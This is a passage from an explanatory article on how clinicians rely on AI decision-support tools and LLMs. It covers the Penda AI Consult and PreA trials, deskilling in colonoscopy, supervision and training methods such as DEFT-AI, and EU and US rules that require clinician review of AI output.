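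Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure. Hospitalisations and deaths were rare in both groups (14 patients with the tool and 17 without).

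These results look contradictory, since slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool, yet the odds ratio suggests fewer. Without adjustment, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{102/4591}{94/4560}\approx 1.08$$

The adjusted figure takes account of which clinic and which officer each patient saw. This matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

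| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,200 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,200 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their own results, but the most likely cause is an imbalance between clinics or officers.

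The adjusted figure is fairer because it mostly compares patients at the same clinic. The researchers had to allow for these groupings because they randomised officers rather than patients. The adjusted figure corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. WEMU reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the unadjusted 2.2% and 2.0%. Both reports are accurate, but readers might conclude from the first that the tool nearly worked and from the second that it did slight harm.

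The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does, so better decisions may barely change how many recover.

### Better notes in the same 11 minutes

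The trial found clearer gains in the records. The panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated how appropriate the diagnosis and treatment plan were and how comprehensive the notes were. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating on each of these. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the LLM cost about 4 US cents per patient.

It is less certain that patients received better care. The tool let officers copy parts of its suggestions into the record, so some of the higher ratings may reflect text that the AI wrote. An officer could paste in a sensible follow-up plan and never mention it to the patient. The researchers found no clear improvement in prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in diagnosing and treating high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest effect.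 Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient.

The unchanged consultation time is also hard to reconcile with the extra 3.4 minutes in the earlier study. The two studies may have measured time differently, or responding to alerts may take time and officers in the trial may have responded less because the trial added no incentives to do so. If that second explanation is right, hospitals should not expect both the error reductions of the coached clinicians and the 11-minute visits of the trial.

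Some officers in the comparison group had presumably used AI Consult before, because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended and Penda had introduced the first version in February 2024. Anything they learned from it would make the groups more alike. GPT-4o is also several generations old. A newer model would probably give better alerts, but the alerts would help only if officers acted on them.

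### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The best evidence on reliance comes from 1,000 red alerts that the trial's physicians reviewed. They rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of these choices unjustified.

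That last figure does not say whether officers trusted the tool too much or too little. A flow diagram in the paper by Agweyu and colleagues makes it possible to find out:

| Physicians' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
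| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Choices judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

Of the 716 unjustified choices, 701 were decisions to follow the advice only partly or not at all. The diagram does not show how many of these concerned safe advice, but the totals give a minimum. Officers partly followed or rejected neutral or unsafe advice only 67 times (25 + 9 + 16 + 17). Even if the physicians considered all 67 of those choices unjustified, at least

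$$701-67=634$$

of the unjustified choices were failures to act fully on safe advice. That is at least 88% of the total, so most of the problem was under-reliance.

How serious it was depends on how one counts the partly followed alerts, because an officer may have done the most important of several things an alert recommended. If only outright rejections count, the same calculation gives at least 188 unjustified refusals of safe advice (214 − 26), or about one red alert in five.

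The physicians may also have been too strict. They worked from the records, which might not show that a patient had refused a test or could not pay for it. They had read the AI's advice before judging the officer's response, so they could have anchored on it themselves. A second panel that judged the officer's plan without seeing the advice would show how much it had affected the physicians' judgments.

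Over-reliance was less common. Officers at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (60%), compared with 712 of the 918 safe ones (78%), so they showed some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe. However, they fully followed safe and unsafe advice at about the same rate (20% and 21%), and 42 unsafe recommendations are too few for precise estimates.

Officers had some reasons to doubt the tool. They told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya, and once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. A user of the second version complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Each poor alert gives officers a reason to dismiss the next one, so more accurate alerts might reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

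Failing to act on an alert can have grave consequences. In the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. This happened in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, so the clinician may not have seen them.

The data on red alerts don't show whether green results falsely reassured officers, leading them to stop looking for problems. There is some reason for concern, because in the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours were therefore informative, but a green tick was far from proof that the treatment was right. Neither study tested whether green ticks made clinicians less careful. Penda could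 test this by hiding the tick in randomly chosen visits and comparing the remaining errors with those in visits where it was shown.

Penda's officers more often rely on AI too little than too much, so a course that mainly taught distrust of AI could make their more common problem worse. They seem to need practice in judging individual alerts, including when to change a plan they have already explained to the patient. This may not be true of physicians using a chatbot that gives wrong advice more often.

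### A chatbot that interviews patients first

A trial in China tested the opposite order, giving doctors the AI's assessment before they met the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with staff help, or see the specialist without it.

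Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, and specialists read the report for about 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Such short visits leave little time to question a ready-made diagnosis, so one might expect considerable over-reliance.

The researchers checked the specialists' notes for signs of copying from PreA's assessments. Copying should make notes on patients who had used PreA differ systematically from notes on those who had not. A classifier, software that sorts items into groups, distinguished the two sets little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt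 the AI's content.

The evidence is weaker than that, because the test could detect wholesale copying but not a specialist who occasionally accepted a wrong diagnosis and recorded it in their usual style. Specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of the cases compared. In most of the remaining cases the specialist had recorded no diagnosis, and outright disagreement was rare. Agreement would be high if PreA was usually right, but also if specialists usually deferred to it. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses as one of the tool's most valuable features, which suggests that these diagnoses influenced their thinking even if their notes did not show it.

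The trial also did not record what specialists thought before they read the report, so its data cannot be used to calculate RAIR or RSR. A better test would have every patient use PreA but show the report to only half of the specialists, much as Penda ran AI Consult in its comparison group without showing clinicians the output. If specialists who saw a wrong diagnosis recorded it more often than those who did not see it, the difference would measure how often PreA misled them.

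## Teaching clinicians and trainees to question AI output

The physicians in Lahore and the clinical officers at Penda had already learned medicine when they began using an LLM. Students and residents (doctors in specialist training) now learn it with an LLM available, and may come to depend on the tool before they can tell when it is wrong. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, warn of three kinds of damage: deskilling; never-skilling, which is failing to acquire a skill at all; and mis-skilling, which is learning a skill wrongly because the AI's errors or biases reinforce bad habits. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, use the example of drivers who forget the local roads, or never learn them, because they rely on satellite navigation.

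Each problem requires a different test. To detect deskilling, researchers can check whether clinicians perform worse than they did before. Trainees who never acquired a skill have no earlier performance to compare, so researchers have to compare trainees who learned with AI to those who learned without it. To find mis-skilling, they would have to check whether trainees working alone repeat mistakes they first saw an AI make.

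Trainees also stand to save the most time by handing work to AI. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted AI scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the health record per eight hours of scheduled time, while residents saved 94 minutes. But residents practise deciding what matters in a case by writing notes, and people remember information better when they produce it than when they only review it.

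Checking AI output takes knowledge that trainees may not yet have. In one study that Abdulnour and colleagues cite, more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. A trainee in the German interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that noticing an error takes a certain amount of knowledge. This may be why the physician Rachael Bedard, in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor* (2026), welcomes AI in her own practice but worries about her students and residents.

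### Skill loss in colonoscopy and with LLMs

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy and does not involve generative AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced software that draws a box around suspicious growths on the live video. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

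The study was not randomised, and critics have suggested other explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. According to Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, doctors also did about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, so they may have paid less attention to each.

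eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports a detection rate of 25.3% with the software switched on, which is lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it. Either they lost more skill in three months than the software could make up for, or something else, such as the workload, lowered both figures.

A Norwegian trial with a better design found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian figures in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

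| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. However, the confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. The inexperienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Using such software may even improve endoscopists' own skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with it did better when they later worked without it, but they studied only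 six endoscopists.

There is much less evidence on LLMs. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence on skill loss only in the Polish study. The search was not exhaustive, and it missed the Norwegian trial. No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians diagnose worse on their own after months of using an LLM.

A few experiments with learners come closer. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, published in November 2026, 44 second-year students prepared for class with and without a chatbot built around their course. With it, they scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher in group discussion, but their later recall did not differ significantly. Outside medicine, Scientific American describes an experiment in which software engineers completed a task with or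 without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in the code. Clinicians who review AI output need the equivalent skill, but one quiz is weak evidence about the effect of several years of residency.

Some doctors doubt that losing skills to AI would matter. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026) that 15 to 20 years later they no longer need to, because surgeons can now deal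 with many complications without open surgery. The comparison with AI holds only if AI's errors can also be fixed without the old skills. Hospitals still count on the clinician to notice when an LLM suggests a wrong diagnosis. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, likewise argues that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance changes as the world changes.

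### DEFT-AI, a structure for supervision

Abdulnour and colleagues want supervisors to treat a trainee's use of AI as an occasion for teaching. The right moment is when the trainee has accepted, or is about to accept, an AI judgement whose reasoning nobody can trace. For this they adapted an older sequence of diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching (DEFT), which relies on questions rather than lecturing:

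1. Diagnosis: the supervisor asks how the trainee summarised the case and arrived at a list of possible diagnoses. They then discuss which tool the trainee used, what they typed and how they tested the answer, to find out whether AI added to the trainee's reasoning or replaced it.
2. Evidence: the trainee gives the findings for and against the diagnosis and explains what they know about the tool's limits. The supervisor may ask them to present the case without AI, which can expose over-reliance.
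3. Feedback: the trainee reflects on what they missed, both in the medicine and in their use of AI, and the supervisor responds.
4. Teaching: the supervisor fills gaps in medical knowledge and shows the trainee how to write better prompts and check the output.
5. AI recommendation: they agree on how the trainee should use AI in similar cases and how closely someone needs to supervise it.

Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI and keeps the critical decisions. A "cyborg" works on a task with the AI, refining its output over several rounds. They recommend the centaur approach for risky or uncertain tasks and the cyborg approach for well-defined, low-risk ones. The University of British Columbia's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* (2026), a guide for medical students, limits the cyborg approach to tasks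 such as drafting emails or study plans.

Dividing tasks can give the clinician an independent opinion in diagnosis, whereas an LLM given the clinician's reasoning from the start may copy it, as Everett and Lopez and their colleagues found. But it is hard to know in advance which tasks are risky. Physicians at Davis found potentially harmful errors in some of their scribe's drafts, even though drafting a routine note seems safe. Trainees are also less able than experienced doctors to recognise that an ordinary-looking case is dangerous.

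### A resident, a chatbot and a patient with fever

Hunton and colleagues describe a second-year emergency medicine resident who sees a young patient with several weeks of recurrent fever and rash, and pain that moves from joint to joint. The rest of this example is invented. The resident asks a chatbot, which gives adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness, as the most likely diagnosis and suggests starting steroids. Convinced, he takes the plan to his supervisor.

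She starts by asking what he thought before he opened the chatbot, not by telling him whether it is right. He says he had considered a viral infection and lupus but had not got much further. Then she asks to see the prompt. He had included the fever, rash and joint pain but not a soft heart murmur, which he had assumed was due to the fever.

Next she asks for the evidence. He can explain why the symptoms fit Still's disease but can't think of anything against it, so she has him open the article the chatbot cited. According to the article, doctors should diagnose Still's disease only after ruling out infection and other causes, which nobody has done for this patient. The murmur now looks important, because together with the fever it could mean endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. Steroids could make an untreated infection worse.

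When she asks where his reasoning went wrong, he says he stopped looking once he had an answer that fitted. She points out that he had asked the chatbot for the most likely diagnosis, not the dangerous ones he needed to rule out. She explains why blood cultures should come before antibiotics or steroids, and they order the cultures and a heart ultrasound. They agree that he will write down his own list of possible diagnoses before consulting a chatbot, include every abnormal finding in the prompt and discuss any risky treatment with her before starting it.

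The same questions would be useful if the chatbot had been right. If a supervisor asks them only when she suspects an error, residents learn that being questioned means the AI was wrong, which could lead to under-reliance. But these conversations take time. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a hospital teaching session, presents DEFT-AI as a one-minute method that supervisors can use on their next ward round, but a minute would hardly be enough to read the prompt and open the source. At five minutes each, six conversations would take half an hour of a shift.

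The method also depends on the supervisor knowing that the trainee used AI. Ochsner warns that when supervisors do not use it openly, residents use it "badly — and privately". Some of the German trainees turned to AI because no senior doctor was available. Hunton and colleagues point out that in an unfamiliar case, the supervisor may not be able to judge the AI's answer either. No published trial appears to have tested whether trainees taught with DEFT-AI catch more errors or make better decisions.

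### Questions for each stage of AI use

Hunton and colleagues divide AI use into four stages and give supervisors a question and an exercise for each. The table condenses their proposal.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What the supervisor asks | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use AI | The trainee uses it by reflex or picks an unsuitable tool | Why did you use AI here, and is there evidence that this tool is safe and effective for it? | Discuss cases where AI is and is not appropriate |
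| Writing the prompt | Missing or leading details shape the answer | What did you include, and what might you have left out? | Compare the answers to different prompts about one case |
| Interpreting the answer | The trainee accepts a fluent answer unchecked | What would you verify before acting, and how? | Judge AI answers against known correct ones |
| Making the decision | The trainee defers to the AI | If this were wrong, how would you know, and what would you do next? | Justify the decision without relying on the AI's recommendation |

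This covers much of the same material as DEFT-AI but puts more emphasis on whether to consult AI at all. The exercise on prompts also addresses variability, because trainees who see two wordings of one case produce different advice are less likely to treat a single answer as settled. They should run each wording several times, though, since the answers may also differ by chance.

The last question is perhaps the most useful, because it makes the trainee plan for the AI being wrong. In the invented case, the answer is that a positive blood culture would point to infection, so the resident should wait for the result before giving steroids. Hunton and colleagues present no data on whether any of this works. They also say clinicians' self-monitoring cannot be the main safeguard, because people tend to consult AI about unfamiliar problems, where they are least able to judge themselves.

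### Practice with flawed answers

Giving learners errors to find is a more direct way to teach error detection. A December 2025 editorial in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, summarised in BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking*, proposes cases in which some AI answers are correct and others intentionally flawed. Learners would accept, amend or reject each answer and justify their choice with primary sources. Without the requirement to cite evidence, a learner who rejected every answer on instinct would look vigilant.

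Raka and colleagues have designed a version for AI scribes. After a simulated consultation, trainees correct a draft note that contains planted omissions, false statements or misattributions. They start with obvious errors of one type and move on to subtler ones, and teachers record how many the trainees find and correct. Later exercises use notes in which every fact is right but the emphasis is wrong, for instance because the most worrying symptom comes last. Trainees also estimate how many errors they caught and compare this with the true number. The comparison could help clinicians like the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, who mostly trusted the drafts whose errors they had missed.

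How many of the answers should be flawed is a difficult question. Suppose a share *e* of AI answers is flawed, and a trainee rejects a share *d* of the flawed answers and a share *f* of the sound ones. The share of rejections that are justified is

$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d+(1-e)f}$$

A trainee who rejects 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones does well in an exercise where half the answers are flawed, because 89% of the rejections are justified. If only 5% of answers are flawed in practice, just 30% of the trainee's rejections will be justified. Teachers should therefore score wrongly rejected answers as well as missed errors, and include some sessions in which errors are rare. Otherwise the exercise could encourage the under-reliance seen at Penda.

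The errors also need regular updating. Raka and colleagues expect AI scribes to make mistakes with multiple speakers, languages other than English and unusual illnesses, but they note that these weak points will change as models improve. Trainees may later need to learn not to distrust AI automatically.

The editorial is an opinion piece, and Raka and colleagues call their framework preliminary. They say no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-written notes or whether practice helps them do so.

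### Working and being examined without AI

Preventing never-skilling requires a different remedy: making sure trainees can do the work themselves. The *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* editorial recommends supervised examinations without AI, particularly for physical examination, communication, teamwork and professional judgement. For other assignments, it assumes that students will use AI and suggests grading how they reached the answer. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees write complete notes without AI at regular intervals throughout training.

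Others would delay trainees' access to AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting AI tools in clinical care until trainees have basic competence, and then monitoring their skills. Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center says in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) that some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years. The British Columbia guide already tells students not to use AI to write clinical notes or to generate diagnoses and treatment plans independently. Students there may not use AI scribes on their own in the first three years, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent.

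A ban protects students' practice in reasoning but gives them no experience of checking AI output before they qualify. It is also unclear when a ban should end. Raka and colleagues want trainees to write competent notes themselves before they edit AI drafts, but no standard defines when they have reached that point. AACOM, which represents US osteopathic medical colleges, takes a milder approach. It advises students to form their own hypothesis and decide what they would do before they ask an AI.

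Hunton and colleagues mention a rule borrowed from aviation, under which qualified clinicians would handle a share of cases, such as one in five, without AI. No trial supports that number. But a hospital that chose the cases at random could track each clinician's unaided performance and detect deskilling early. Patients in those cases would lose any benefit the AI provides, so simulated cases may be preferable where a tool clearly improves care.

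An examination without AI measures whether a doctor can reason alone, but a doctor who passes it may still accept a chatbot's wrong answer, as experienced physicians in several trials did. Medical schools would need a separate examination that includes flawed AI output to test whether doctors catch the errors.

### Programmes for staff and supervisors

The National Health Service (NHS) in England began work on teaching clinicians to question AI output before LLMs were common in clinics. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* lists five biases that training should help clinicians recognise. Automation bias and confirmation bias (accepting output uncritically because it matches one's own view) lead to over-reliance. The other three lead to under-reliance: general scepticism about AI, ignoring alerts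 after too many false ones, and dismissing advice because it contradicts one's intuition.

The clinicians and other experts interviewed for the NHS work also suggested recording the clinician's first opinion, the AI's output and the final decision. Supervisors could then use real disagreements as teaching cases. The NHS work advises on what training should cover but does not provide a course, and it sets no hours or attendance rules. It drew on interviews and earlier research and did not test whether training changes decisions. It was last reviewed in April 2023, and its examples are mostly tools that make predictions or flag images.

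Newer material deals with LLMs but is mostly brief. A handout from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI, 2026) tells supervisors to use DEFT-AI when specialist trainees consult AI and to have the trainees think out loud. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* introduces the method to teaching staff. Chang and Day's workshop covers prompting, AI's limitations and supervision, and participants plan one way to use AI in their own teaching within three months. None of these programmes appears to set minimum hours, require attendance or have published results on error detection or patient care.

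Medical students do not get much better training. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues looked at public information from the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding. Two had made AI part of the core curriculum, two had pilots, and none covered AI scribes. Individual efforts include the student-taught workshop in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, which covers the risks and lets students practise retrieving evidence and making clinical decisions with LLMs.

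Penda's weekly coaching is still the programme with the best evidence from real care, although its effect cannot be separated from that of the software fixes.

### Warnings or practice

Telling clinicians about AI errors probably doesn't help much. The physicians in the Lahore trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did considerably worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Sánchez notes that training aimed only at cognitive biases has had inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes won't help a doctor who doesn't know that diagnosing Still's disease requires ruling out infection.

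Pan, Liu and Liu argue in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* that traditional safety training alone cannot solve the problem. In their framework, which is also untested, courses would move from basic AI literacy to verification, such as checking a recommendation against physiology, guidelines and the particular patient, and checking how recent the cited evidence is. Hospitals would supply templates and software safeguards so that clinicians do not have to improvise these checks.

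Supporters of training can reply that repeated practice in finding errors, with feedback on each one missed, has barely been tried. The Lahore course included some practice in evaluating output, but its effect is unknown. Radiologists get better at reading scans by seeing many and learning which ones they got wrong, and clinicians may get better at reading AI output the same way.

A fairly inexpensive trial could settle this. Researchers would randomly assign residents either to practise on flawed drafts with feedback or to spend the same time in lectures about AI errors. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians adequately corrected about 30% of the faulty drafts. If practice raised this to 50%, a trial with about 190 residents would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each resident checked only one faulty draft. Fewer residents would be enough if each checked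 several. The test should take place months after the training and include many sound drafts. It should also record how long residents take, because a method that works only by doubling the time spent on each draft would be impractical in a busy clinic.

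## Rules that require clinician review, and the case for dropping it

Under some laws, clinicians are already expected to check AI output, though medical schools and hospitals can choose how to teach them to do it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says clinicians are shifting from decision-makers to reviewers, the "final filter" before AI output reaches the patient. It warns that this depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. The main rules include little to check how well clinicians review. Some doctors and investors now argue that, for certain tasks, patients would be better off if no clinician reviewed the AI's output.

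### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's approval before sale. Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

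This duty falls on the company that makes the system, and the company only has to make awareness possible. Article 14 does not require a clinician to read every output or catch any minimum share of errors. A company could perhaps comply with a warning in the manual and an override button on the screen. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on makers, does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives a doctor 40 drafts to check in half an hour encourages over-reliance, even if the manual warns against it. Awareness is also a modest goal, since it did not protect the trained physicians in Lahore.

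The article has a stricter rule, with no equivalent for medical AI, for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public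 authorities have a separate rule. A hospital could therefore be using a device in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14.

Medical AI may never have to meet all of Article 14. The July regulation allows the European Commission to limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A separate proposal to revise the EU's medical device law would go further by making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, warned in March that safeguards such as human oversight would then no longer apply automatically unless the Commission reintroduced them. The proposal was still under debate in September, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half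 Of Europe's Reform*.

Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still meet specific requirements on competence and training. The Commission's new power to limit requirements covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it does not apply to Article 26. For medical devices, though, Article 26 is also delayed until August 2028.

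A bigger gap is that many tools clinicians use are probably not high-risk systems. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A general chatbot that its maker does not sell for diagnosis would probably fall outside Article 14, even if a doctor uses it for diagnosis every day.

### A weaker duty to train staff

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers far more tools because it applies to anyone who provides AI systems or uses them professionally, whatever the risk. It originally required organisations to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account staff members' knowledge and experience and the people affected. Under the new text, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

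The European Parliament and Council's reasons are that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller companies. According to Mondaq, organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify anyone's competence.

A hospital could therefore comply by running a course like the one in Lahore and keeping an attendance list, even if the doctors who attended still accepted wrong advice. The old wording did not set a test either, but a regulator could have asked how a hospital knew that its staff's literacy was sufficient. An EU board of national representatives must now recommend common objectives for AI literacy. The board could include error detection, but its recommendations would not be binding.

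### American and English rules on messages, records and notes

The main American laws are closer to daily clinical work. California's AB 3030, as it took effect in January 2025, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. These messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and explain how to reach a human. But the clinic or hospital can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

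Review is thus optional, and it exempts a message from the disclaimer. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most physicians missed errors in faulty drafts. Under this law, patients would have received those messages without a disclaimer because a physician had read them. Patients who think their doctor wrote a message have less reason to question odd advice than those who know AI wrote it. The law would protect patients better if it also required reviewed messages to disclose the AI's role.

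Texas SB 1188 took effect in September 2025. As passed, it allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients that they use AI. A practitioner who reads every record but misses half the errors could still argue that they complied.

US federal law, by contrast, has a 2016 statute under which some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device, so it avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that professionals must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on them. This condition does not require clinicians to carry out that review. Physicians using CORA, the dermatology tool, could inspect its evidence and still followed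 some of its wrong answers.

In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA said automation bias was more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when decisions are urgent. The agency relaxed its position on single recommendations in January 2026. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues somewhat supports that change, because radiologists followed wrong advice more often when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses than when it gave one.

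Under the NHS's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes in England, clinicians should check and approve the output before they rely on it. The guidance is not law, but an organisation that ignored it would have trouble defending itself after an accident.

| Rule | Who must do what | Does it test how well people review? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (medical devices from August 2028) | Makers must design systems that people can oversee | No |
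| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations must support staff AI literacy | No |
| California AB 3030 | Clinics must add a disclaimer unless a licensed provider reviews the message | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners must review records created with AI | No, but medical board standards apply |
| US rules on decision support | Exempt software must let professionals review the basis for its advice | No |
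| NHS England scribe guidance | Clinicians should check and approve the output | It sets no pass mark |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. Regulators may find attendance lists and signatures easier to inspect. But a hospital can measure that share by planting errors in drafts and stopping any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient. If reviewers caught 70% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. With 200 planted errors, it would be about 6 points, precise enough to show whether a new course or a change in workload made much difference.

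### Liability when a reviewer misses an error

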